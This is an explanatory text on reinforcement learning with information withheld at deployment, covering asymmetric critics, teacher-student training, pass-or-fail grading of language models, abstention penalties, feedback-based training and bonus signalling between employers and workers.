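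Researchers now often call the nested search bilevel reinforcement learning. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) studies how efficiently an algorithm can perform this search, but it evaluates each reward at an optimal solution to the agent's own problem. The optimal reward problem is most useful when the agent cannot find such a solution.

Language models can also run the outer search. In *GARDEN* (2026), a language model writes a reward program for a team of agents, using evidence from several development scenarios. The program is then frozen and used to train new policies on scenarios the language model has not seen. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) measures which behaviours a candidate reward encourages and uses the results to repair that reward.

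In some recent work, the reward draws on environments that the agent never trains in. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training simulated robots in a few environments so that they can cope with others whose physics differs slightly. The developer also has a larger set of validation environments but receives only a total score from each. In each round, the method trains several policies with different rewards, scores them in the validation environments, and uses the scores to choose the next rewards. The best policy becomes the starting point for the next round, so part of any improvement may come from selecting policies rather than from the rewards.

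The resulting policies did better in new environments than policies trained on the original reward, and did about as well as policies trained directly in both sets of environments. The scores thus gave the training procedure useful information about how the physics tends to vary, which the training environments alone did not supply. But the robot still chooses its actions from the state it observes, and neither the reward nor the scores show it which version of the physics it is facing.

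## Training with information that is withheld in use

A developer who trains warehouse robots in a simulator has access to the full state of each simulated warehouse, including any pallet in aisle 7. The robots will not have the full state of a real warehouse. Many training methods still use the simulated state in a part of the learner that the developer removes before the robots start work.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, divide these methods into two types. In one, the component that predicts returns receives the state. In the other, a teacher chooses actions using the state, and a student learns to copy the teacher from observations alone. Both types are meant to produce a policy that achieves J*.

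### Actors and critics

An actor-critic algorithm trains two components. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the return that the actor will earn from its current situation. After each action, the algorithm compares the outcome with the prediction:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes that action more likely; a negative δ makes it less likely. The actor runs without the critic after training, so the critic can receive the simulator's state while the actor receives only its own history. Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic.

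The simplest version gives the critic only the state. A state is often much shorter than a history, so its value is easier to learn. But Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that using only the state can bias the actor's updates.

Suppose again that reading the 85% accurate sensor in the two-door problem gives a reward of −1. The agent can read the sensor once and open the door it indicates, or open a door without reading it. Early in training, the agent reads the sensor in 5% of episodes and opens a random door in the rest. Without discounting, its expected return is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.3 at the start of an episode and 7 just after it reads the sensor.

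The state is the location of the prize, which the reading does not change. A critic that receives only the state must therefore assign the same value before and after the reading. If it learns from complete returns, it predicts the average return over all visits to the state, (0.3 + 0.05 × 7)/1.05, or about 0.62.

| What the critic receives | Average δ for reading the sensor | Average δ for opening a random door |
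|---|---|---|
| State only | −1 + 0.62 − 0.62 = −1 | 0 − 0.62 = −0.62 |
| History only | −1 + 7 − 0.3 = 5.7 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| History and state | 5.7 | −0.3 |

The state-only critic scores reading the sensor below opening a random door, so the agent learns to stop reading, even though reading is worth 6 and opening at random is worth 0. If the agent had started out reading the sensor in more than one episode in 12, the same critic would have scored reading higher.

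Baisero and Amato's general proof uses two histories that leave the agent with the same belief but lead it to act differently. The histories have different true values, but averaging a state-only critic's predictions over the belief gives the same value for both. If the agent has memory, the critic may never converge, because the histories that could have led to a state vary over time and the state may therefore have no well-defined value.

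Their remedy is to give the critic both the history and the state. In the example, this critic predicts 10 after a correct reading and −10 after a wrong one. The average is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7, the value of the history. In general,

E[V(h, s) | h] = V(h)

Since the actor chooses its action from the history alone, the average update is the same as with an accurate history-only critic.

### Why a hidden-state potential is safe and a state-only critic is not

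The formula for δ is a shaped reward with the critic's prediction as the potential. A state-only critic can do harm even though potentials that depend on a hidden state preserve the ranking of policies.

The actor's update uses a single δ, so the prediction for the next situation stays in the update as an estimate of all later rewards, and this estimate is wrong. If the algorithm added up δ over the rest of the episode, the intermediate predictions would cancel. Reading the sensor would then score −1 + 7 − 0.62 = 5.38 and opening a random door would score −0.62, which gives the correct gap of 6. But complete returns are noisier, which is why algorithms use the critic's estimate.

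### Tests on navigation tasks

Baisero and Amato compared the three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. In the two versions of Heaven-Hell, a corridor leads to two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −1. A priest in a side branch can tell the agent which exit has which reward. Only agents trained with the history-and-state critic learned to solve either version. At the fork, the state-only critic gave the same prediction whether or not the agent had visited the priest.

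The history-and-state critic also did better than both other critics in two shopping tasks. It matched the history-only critic in three tasks and the state-only critic in one, the only task in which the state-only critic was competitive.

### Central critics for teams

In a team, a central critic can receive every agent's history while each agent acts only on its own history. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2023) examines the common belief that this helps agents cooperate. It proves that an accurate central critic based on all the histories gives each agent the same average update as an accurate critic based on that agent's history alone. Although the central critic can distinguish between situations that differ only in what teammates have seen or done, the agent cannot, so its updates average over them.

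They illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share the reward:

| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: second action | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: third action | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's three actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average. A central critic can learn that the agents earn 11 when both choose their first action, but the average update still favours agent 1's third action. In 50 runs per method, the agents settled on their third actions, which together earn 5, whether they had separate critics or a central one. A single controller that chose both actions found the pair that earns 11. Unlike the helpful potential in Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, the central critic did not steer the agents to the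 better equilibrium.

A central critic can also make updates noisier. In another of the examples, each agent sees a random bit and guesses the other's. The team earns 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Every policy earns 0 on average, and an accurate separate critic always predicts 0. An accurate central critic takes both bits as input, so its values are 10, 0 or −10, with a variance of 50. This kind of critic leaves the effect of teammates in the training signal, whereas difference rewards remove much of it. Adding the state to the critic's input can increase the variance further. The extra variance may be worth accepting in practice, because such critics are often easier to train accurately.

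State-only critics can be biased in teams too. Lyu and colleagues work through a version of the decentralised tiger problem in which both agents listen twice and then open a door. The state-only critic values listening at −18.175, whatever the agents have heard. The correct value is −16.175 at the start, and about 17.9 once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 for the second case, which leaves out the cost of listening again.)

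### What one benchmark can show

The best critic in their experiments depended on the task. The state-only critic did best in most of the StarCraft combat scenarios, where its bias is small because units too far away for an agent to see rarely affect what the agent should do. The history-and-state critic did best in a predator-and-prey task. In the decentralised tiger problem, separate critics did better than a central one based on histories, because agents with the central critic stopped listening and opened a door they had chosen in advance.

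In one task, the bias even seemed to help. Two agents could push a box to a nearby target for a reward of 10 or to a distant target for a reward of 100. Agents trained with a state-only critic learned to reach the distant target, while those trained with separate critics or a central history-based critic went for the nearby one.

A good result on StarCraft is therefore evidence that a method works on tasks where an agent's latest observation is nearly enough to act on, but only weak evidence that it would teach agents to look for information and remember it. For unfamiliar tasks, Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-and-state critic.

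### The error that the state removes

An accurate critic that sees only the history gives the same average update as an accurate critic that also sees the state, so the unbiasedness result does not explain why adding the state should help. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) look for the benefit in how accurately the critic can learn.

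They consider an agent that acts on a summary of its history, such as its latest observation. Different histories can have the same summary, which they call aliasing. In their example, the left door leads to a treasure room and the right door to a tiger's room. The agent can tell the doors apart, but both rooms are dark. Once it enters a room, it stays there forever. It receives a reward of 1 per step in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger's room.

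Suppose the agent always enters, starts in each of the four places equally often, and has γ = 0.9. Standing at the left door is then worth 9, and at the right door 0. A critic that receives only the summary can value darkness at 5 and both doors at 4.5, the same mistake as in the example of the robot with two identical-looking unloading bays. A critic that also receives the state can value the two dark rooms at 10 and 0, which gives the correct values for the doors.

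For critics that are linear functions of fixed features, Lambrechts and colleagues prove a limit on the expected error after a finite number of updates. Without the state, it is

error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias

- **ε_td** is the error from limited training, which shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4) after K updates.
- **ε_app** arises because a linear function may not fit the true values.
- **ε_shift** arises because the situations that the critic updates differ in frequency from those a few steps later, on which it bases its estimates.
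- **ε_alias** depends on how far the belief based on the agent's summary differs from the belief based on its full history.

Giving the critic the state as well removes the last term, which more training would not have done. A similar term disappears from the bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for an agent with the same summary.

Another term in the upper bound on the policy's error may grow, because the actor's update has to fit more detailed values. The analysis compares only upper bounds, so it identifies a possible source of improvement but doesn't guarantee that the state will help. If the summary keeps everything in the history that matters for the belief, ε_alias is zero for both critics.

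### Using only part of the state

The critic may not need the full state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, first released in 2025, prove that a critic can receive the history and any signal i that depends on the state without biasing the average update. The proof again averages over what the agent cannot see:

E[Q(h, i, a) | h] = Q(h, a)

The signal must be independent of the agent's action, given the history. A signal generated from the current state before the agent acts meets this condition, but a recording of the action would not.

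Ebi and colleagues tested different signals in an artificial problem with five state features. The agent saw the first two, while the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. They measured performance by adding up average test returns over training, so a higher total could reflect faster learning, a better final policy or both.

| Extra signal for the critic | Total return during training |
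|---|---|
| None | 106,000 |
| Features 1 and 2, which the agent already sees | 107,000 |
| Features 1, 2 and 4 | 108,000 |
| Features 1, 2 and 5 | 110,000 |
| Features 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 123,000 |
| All five features | 119,000 |

The standard deviations over ten runs were about 16,000 to 18,000, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The gain from adding both reward-related features is clearer. The actor's inputs were the same in every row, so this gain does not come from the agent seeing those features.

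They also compared critics on 12 benchmark tasks, with 20 runs each. Critics given a well-chosen partial signal often did as well as critics given the full state, or better, though the full state did slightly better in a version of Heaven-Hell. In a task that only required remembering the first card, the critic without any extra signal did best.

Ebi and colleagues propose two statistical tests to help designers choose a signal. The first, which can be run before training, checks whether the signal is related to the part of the return that the history does not predict. The second checks whether adding the signal makes a trained critic's predictions more accurate.

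### A teacher that never needs to look

One signal a critic could receive is the action a fully informed expert would take. Teacher-student training uses such an expert more directly, by training the student to choose the same actions as the expert.

In the two-door problem where reading the sensor reduces the reward, a teacher that sees the prize opens the correct door immediately and earns 10, so it never reads the sensor. The student sees the teacher open the left door in half of the episodes and the right door in the other half, but its own observations are the same in both cases. It can copy the teacher most closely by opening each door half the time, which earns 0 on average. Reading the sensor first would earn 6.

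More demonstrations would not help, because none of them includes a sensor reading. Letting the student act and having the teacher correct it would not help either, because the teacher would never recommend reading the sensor.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives a similar example in which opening the correct door earns a reward of 1, opening the wrong one earns 0, and listening reduces the reward by 0.1. The student earns 0.5 on average by copying the teacher but could earn 0.9 by listening first.

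Copying can fail even when there is no information to gather. In their second example, the agent cannot listen, and opening the correct door earns 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The student again copies the teacher by choosing at random, which earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn 1. The teacher's actions show which door is correct each time, but not that a correct choice on the left is worth twice as much.

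Cai and colleagues show that this approach can fail to produce a near-optimal student even in a class of POMDPs whose observations are informative enough to make learning easier. They also identify a "deterministic filter condition" under which it succeeds with polynomially many samples and polynomial computation. The condition covers, for example, problems in which the last few observations and actions determine the state, so the student can work out what the teacher sees.

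For the informative class in which copying fails, an actor-critic method uses the simulator's states to learn accurate beliefs. It needs a polynomial number of samples, and its computing time grows somewhat faster than a polynomial. But access to the state during training does not make every POMDP tractable. Finding the best history-based policy is in general as hard as planning with a known model, even if the learner sees the true states after every episode.

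Copying a teacher is still attractive because it takes less computation than reinforcement learning without the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off in a theoretical model and in simulated walking tasks.

### Keeping the teacher within reach

Li and colleagues address the problem by training the teacher and student together. They call them the guider and the learner. In its basic form, guided policy optimization repeats four steps:

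1. The guider, which sees the state, acts in the simulator and collects experience.
2. The algorithm improves the guider slightly by reinforcement learning.
3. The learner, which sees only its observations, trains to match the guider's choices.
4. The algorithm resets the guider to the learner's policy.

The last step is what makes the learner gather information. Suppose both start by usually opening a random door but follow the sensor whenever they have read it. The actions then have these values for the guider:

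| Action | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Open the right door | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Read the sensor | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A small update makes the guider more likely to open the correct door and to read the sensor. When the learner copies the guider, the changes for the two doors cancel out because the learner can't tell the two cases apart, but the change for reading the sensor remains. The guider then starts the next round from a policy that reads the sensor more often. A teacher trained to the end would choose the action worth 10 in each case and stop reading the sensor.

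Li and colleagues prove that, if each step is exact, the learner's policy changes as it would under a standard form of reinforcement learning, even though the learner only copies the guider. In practice, they let the guider stay slightly ahead of the learner and limit how far their policies can differ. Their two main versions also train the learner directly on rewards.

All versions found the best policy in both small door problems. Li and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots, removing the joint velocities from the learner's observations and adding noise. The two main versions generally did best, followed by an actor-critic method whose critic received the state. Methods that relied on a separately trained teacher did well on only two robots, and their performance fell quickly as the noise increased.

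The main versions also did best on most of 15 memory tasks, but not on two of the harder ones, at least with the settings used for all the tasks. When the learner fails to remember what it needs, it cannot follow a guider that can move too far ahead of it.

### Where the gain comes from

Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps a critic by acting as a ready-made feature of the history, so the critic does not have to learn one. They reject the explanation that the state helps because it contains information the history lacks. The actor's update requires the value of the history, which the history already determines. In theory, the algorithm could replace the true state with one drawn at random from the agent's belief, and the critic's values would have the same average and spread.

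On this account, using the state in training mainly makes learning faster or more reliable, which fits Lambrechts and colleagues' finding that the state removes an error in the critic's estimates. It can also lead to a better final policy, as in Heaven-Hell, where agents trained with the other critics never learned to solve the task. But all the agents could have asked the priest and then taken the correct exit, so J* was the same for all of them.

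Like rewards used only for training, the simulator's state could help a warehouse robot learn lasting facts, such as when a detour to check an aisle is worthwhile, but not whether a pallet is in aisle 7 this morning.

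## Language models trained by graders that know the answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is a policy whose history is the prompt and the text written so far. Developers often train them on questions with known answers. A grader, usually a program, compares the model's answer with a reference answer or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The model never receives the reference answer, and the grader is usually absent when people use the model.

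A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so a pass counts as +0.75 and a fail as −0.25. The algorithm makes every token in the passing answers more likely and every token in the failing answers less likely. All tokens in a failing answer get the same −0.25, even if the answer contains nine correct steps and only one mistake.

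### How much one score can convey

The information in an outcome is −log₂ of its probability, so surprising outcomes carry more. If a model passes with probability p, one score carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Information in a pass | Information in a fail | Average per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 6.64 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.08 bits |
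| 0.1% | 9.97 bits | 0.0014 bits | 0.01 bits |

At a pass rate of 1%, nearly every score is a fail, which is the result one would predict without grading. GRPO also provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails, which happens about 72% of the time with 32 answers per question.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares these averages with supervised learning, which shows the model the correct answer and gives it −log₂ p bits, or 6.64 at a pass rate of 1%. A pass in reinforcement learning gives the same amount, but at that rate the model passes only once in a hundred attempts. Patel argues that a model spends most of its training at low pass rates, because each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation. This would explain why reinforcement learning often needs easy questions first, and why playing against an equal opponent, which keeps the pass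 rate near 50%, has worked well.

### Counting bits over a training run

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applies this reasoning to whole training runs. In a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, each update is a direction multiplied by a number, the advantage. The direction depends only on the text the model wrote, so the update can't contain more information about the grader's standard than the advantage does. For a pass-or-fail score, that is at most about one bit per answer, however long the answer is.

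This argument predicts that a model needs few adjustable parameters to learn everything the scores convey. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or about 26,000 at a pass rate of 1%. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Training even the smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. The result fits the argument, although it does not measure how many bits the model learned.

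Others have since tested the idea. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports that, in 60 small training runs on memorising a random number, pass-or-fail learning was slower than supervised learning, as predicted. Training only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with *TinyLoRA*, a method from Meta's FAIR laboratory, brought the model to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. Thinking Machines Lab had avoided Qwen2.5 in its main tests because the model's developers had already trained it on data that improves its mathematics. Training the 13 parameters may therefore mostly have brought out skills that the model already had.

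The one-bit limit applies to policy gradients, not to all learning from experience. Thinking Machines Lab notes that an algorithm could get more information from each attempt if it also learned to predict its observations.

### Facts that recur and facts that don't

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned.

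Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. A guess has a 1/365 chance of being right, so its score provides about 0.027 bits of information on average, while the date contains 8.5 bits. If the same question were repeated and the model tried a new date each time, it would find the right one after 183 attempts on average, and training could then store it. But those 183 scores would not help the model guess anyone else's birthday.

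A birthday is a lasting fact, like the prize that is always behind the left door. Some policy therefore gives everyone's birthday correctly, and J* includes that policy, but training cannot find it if no reward depended on the missing dates. Questions about facts that change are harder still, and no policy can do better than chance at naming the card a user has just drawn.

Methods such as checking a calculation recur across questions, so a model can learn them on some and use them on others. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with pass-or-fail rewards on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions that require combining facts. The model then answered 93% of questions correctly on a test of school mathematics, but only 5% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. The researchers attribute errors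 on such tests largely to missing knowledge.

Some factual errors have a different cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that depend on two facts, and checked separately whether they knew each one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew both, it still answered wrongly 19% of the time at a low reasoning setting, but only 2.6% at a high one. Rewards could in principle reduce these errors, because the model already has the facts and needs to use them better.

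### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under pass-or-fail grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. Guessing with a probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q)L on average, so abstaining is better when

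L > q/(1 − q)

For q = 20%, any penalty above 0.25 is enough. A designer who wants the model to answer only when it is more than t confident should set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper gives 2 for a threshold of 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing partly because developers choose training methods by their results on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. According to the paper, extra tests for made-up answers would not change this while the main tests still favour guessing. It proposes instead that the main tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can tell when to guess.

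*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, an earlier version of the test of obscure facts. The o4-mini model scores slightly higher on accuracy, although more than three-quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. It is the more accurate of the two when the questions state how they will be scored.

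In another test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 questions twice and abstained when they judged their two answers inconsistent. With this simple safeguard, every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard.

### Training a model to abstain

A penalty can only change what the model does when it is unsure; it doesn't give the model any answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

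A fixed reward suits only one level of caution. He et al. wanted a single model to follow whatever confidence target t appears in the prompt. An earlier attempt had used the penalty t/(1 − t) in training, but the model behaved the same way at every target. He et al. traced this failure largely to the way the original form of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

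Suppose half of a group's answers are wrong and the other half are abstentions:

| | Target of 50% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Final advantage of a wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Final advantage of abstaining | +1 | +1 |

The division removes the size of the penalty, so the two targets have the same effect on the model even though the designer put the target into the reward. This happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards, and most groups in training contained one or two.

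He and colleagues left out the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets. This scaling does not change when answering is worthwhile. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the trained model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, on average over eight tests. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

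On SimpleQA Verified, the small model's accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, almost the same as after ordinary pass-or-fail training. Its score with penalties improved from −0.213 to −0.107, which suggests that it answered fewer questions but was no better at choosing which ones to answer. To learn when to abstain, a model needs some sign of whether its answer is right, and this model seems to have had few such signs for obscure facts.

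### Showing the score to the model

If the model sees its score and can try again, the reward becomes an observation, as it does for an agent that uses rewards to update its beliefs. How much it helps depends on how many answers are still plausible. With two possible answers, a failing score reveals the correct one, as the first payoff does when the agent in the two-door problem chooses twice. A failing score raises the chance that the next guess is right from 1/4 to 1/3 when there are four equally likely options, and from 1/365 to 1/364 when the answer is an unknown birthday.

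Written feedback can convey much more. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, worked with programming problems whose tests return messages such as "division by zero", along with the line number and the input that caused the error. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, solved about 28% of the problems by itself. They compared the effects of adding different material to its prompt, including a correct solution if one of the model's other attempts at the same problem had passed. They also trained the model with each kind of material and tested it without any:

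| Material in the prompt | Accuracy with the material, before training | Accuracy without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Correct solution from another attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Including the failed attempt in the prompt made the model more likely to repeat it. The new program produced the same test messages as the old one 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the failed attempt.

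*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared written criticism with a bare score. In one condition, a large model criticised a smaller model's first answer, and the smaller model then tried again. In the other, the smaller model learned only whether its first answer was correct. On logic puzzles and mathematics, models trained with written criticism generally did better on both their first and second answers. The large model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smaller one, so its greater ability probably explains part of the benefit.

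### Learning from feedback that will be absent

Users usually want a good first answer. Song and colleagues found that practising revising answers after criticism does not reliably teach a model to give one, since it can learn to follow criticism without learning to avoid the mistake. They developed two remedies. In self-distillation, the model revises its answer after reading the criticism, then trains to produce the successful revisions from the original question alone. In feedback modelling, the model also trains to predict the criticism, so it can learn even when every answer fails.

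The table gives the accuracy of first answers, without feedback:

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Practice in revising | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

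Practice in revising greatly improved first answers in Binary Matrix but not in the other three tasks. The two remedies helped much more with the puzzles, whose test questions closely resembled the training questions, than with mathematics.

Hübotter and colleagues use feedback without asking for a revision. They take the model's original answer and compute how likely each token would have been if the model had already seen the feedback. The training signal for a token is

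log [P(token | question, feedback) / P(token | question)]

In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that n should not be included. With this feedback in its prompt, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of its code that sets the end of the range, so training discourages that part and leaves the rest almost unchanged. GRPO would have discouraged the whole answer.

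On the programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. It still did better than GRPO when the researchers averaged its signal over each answer, making it no more detailed than GRPO's. The benefit therefore did not come only from locating mistakes. The method depends on the model's ability to understand feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

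Training can also continue while the model works on a single problem. Hübotter and colleagues chose problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Pass-or-fail training can't start until the model has solved the problem, but error messages are available from the first attempt. When the model updated its weights after each attempt, it needed a third as many attempts to become as likely to find a solution as it was with repeated sampling or a continuing conversation. Here, the training signal did convey facts about the current problem, because the problem stayed the same from one attempt to the next.

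### Private hints from a stronger model

Developers can also give a model privileged information before it answers. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions of a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.1, as it planned trips and served simulated customers. They gave these actions to smaller models as hints during training, but not in the final tests.

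The main method, π-Distill, trains the same network in two roles. As a teacher, it receives the hint and trains to complete the task. As a student, it is given only the task and trains on the teacher's successful attempts. The teacher can act in ways that make no sense without the hint, so a penalty keeps the two roles' behaviour similar. In a second method, the student makes the attempts, and training moves its choices towards those the teacher would have made.

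The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over three runs, on tasks that were not used in training:

| Training | Travel planning | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Copying the strong model's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| π-Distill, training both roles | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
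| Second method | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |

None of the training tasks for the service assistants involved airlines, and the airline results varied a lot between runs. In travel planning, π-Distill came close to the strong model's 45.0% after training on only 45 tasks. The students had no hints for the new tasks, so they must have learned methods that also worked on those tasks.

Some hints at first made Qwen3-8B worse at travel planning. With those hints, training only the student produced almost no improvement, while also training the teacher to use them produced large gains. In other runs, the teacher learned to ignore the hint, so it could not pass the hint's information on to the student.

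The researchers also varied how detailed the hints were. Some listed each action in full, including details such as a customer's name, and others gave only the type of action, such as looking up a customer. Unlike a customer's name, the habit of looking up the account first is useful with the next customer. In retail service, training only the student worked best with the shorter hints, which changed the teacher's behaviour least. The second method often did best with the full hints.

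## Reward rules chosen by someone who knows more than the agent

A designer can convey a fact through the choice of a reward rule, if the agent learns the rule before it acts. Suppose a pallet blocks aisle 7 on 10% of days. The controller posts a notice of a penalty for entering the aisle on 90% of those days and, by mistake, on 5% of the others. A robot that knows these figures and sees the notice can work out the probability that the aisle is blocked:

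0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3

It can do this without entering the aisle or losing any points.

People draw similar conclusions from pay. WashU's *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels* describes a study by Cynthia Cryder and colleagues in which volunteers treated high pay for joining a research study as a sign of risk.

### An employer who knows how hard the task is

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, model an employer who chooses a bonus and a worker who tries to infer the reason for it. The employer knows c, how hard or unpleasant the task is for the worker. The worker has only an impression of c, denoted σ, which the employer can't see. If the worker makes the effort, the task succeeds with probability θ. Success is worth V to the worker and W to the employer, who then pays the bonus b.

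The worker estimates the cost from both the impression and the bonus, and makes the effort if

θ(V + b) ≥ E[c | σ, b]

A higher bonus increases the left side, but it may also increase the right side, because the worker wonders why the employer is offering so much.

The employer's expected profit is

θ × P(the worker makes the effort | c, b) × (W − b)

An employer who knows a task is hard expects the worker to have a poor impression of it and perhaps to refuse it without extra pay. If the task is easy, the employer can rely on the worker's good impression and save that money. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, in equilibrium, employers never offer lower bonuses for harder tasks, and a higher bonus lowers the worker's opinion of the task. The higher bonus still makes effort more likely, since otherwise no employer would pay it.

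The result depends on the worker's private impression. Without it, the employer could predict the worker's response to every bonus. The same bonus would then be best for easy and hard tasks, because a task's difficulty doesn't directly affect the employer's profit.

### A worked case

Suvorov (2019), in *Two experiments on the interaction of information, incentives and motivation*, gives figures for a simplified version. The task costs the worker 15 or 45, with equal probability, and the worker's impression is right 75% of the time. Effort earns the worker and the employer 30 each, before the cost and any bonus. The employer can offer a bonus of 20 or none.

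In equilibrium, the employer never offers the bonus for an easy task and offers it for two-thirds of hard ones. Bayes' rule then gives the worker's estimates:

| What the worker has to go on | Probability that the task is hard | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 30 |
| No bonus | 25% | 22.5 |
| No bonus and a good impression | 10% | 18 |
| No bonus and a bad impression | 50% | 30 |
| A bonus of 20 | 100% | 45 |

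Before taking the impression into account, the worker expects a cost of 22.5 without the bonus and 45 with it. The worker still accepts the bonus, because 30 + 20 is more than 45. But if the employer later withdrew it, the worker would refuse to repeat the task.

The employer offers the bonus for only some hard tasks, because otherwise its absence would prove that a task was easy. Every worker would then accept without a bonus, and an employer with a hard task could save 20 by withholding it. In equilibrium, workers are suspicious enough that withholding the bonus gains the employer nothing. A worker with a bad impression and no bonus expects the cost to equal the gain, and makes the effort only one time in nine. With a hard task, the employer therefore earns 30 − 20 = 10 with the bonus and 30 × (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9) = 10 without it.

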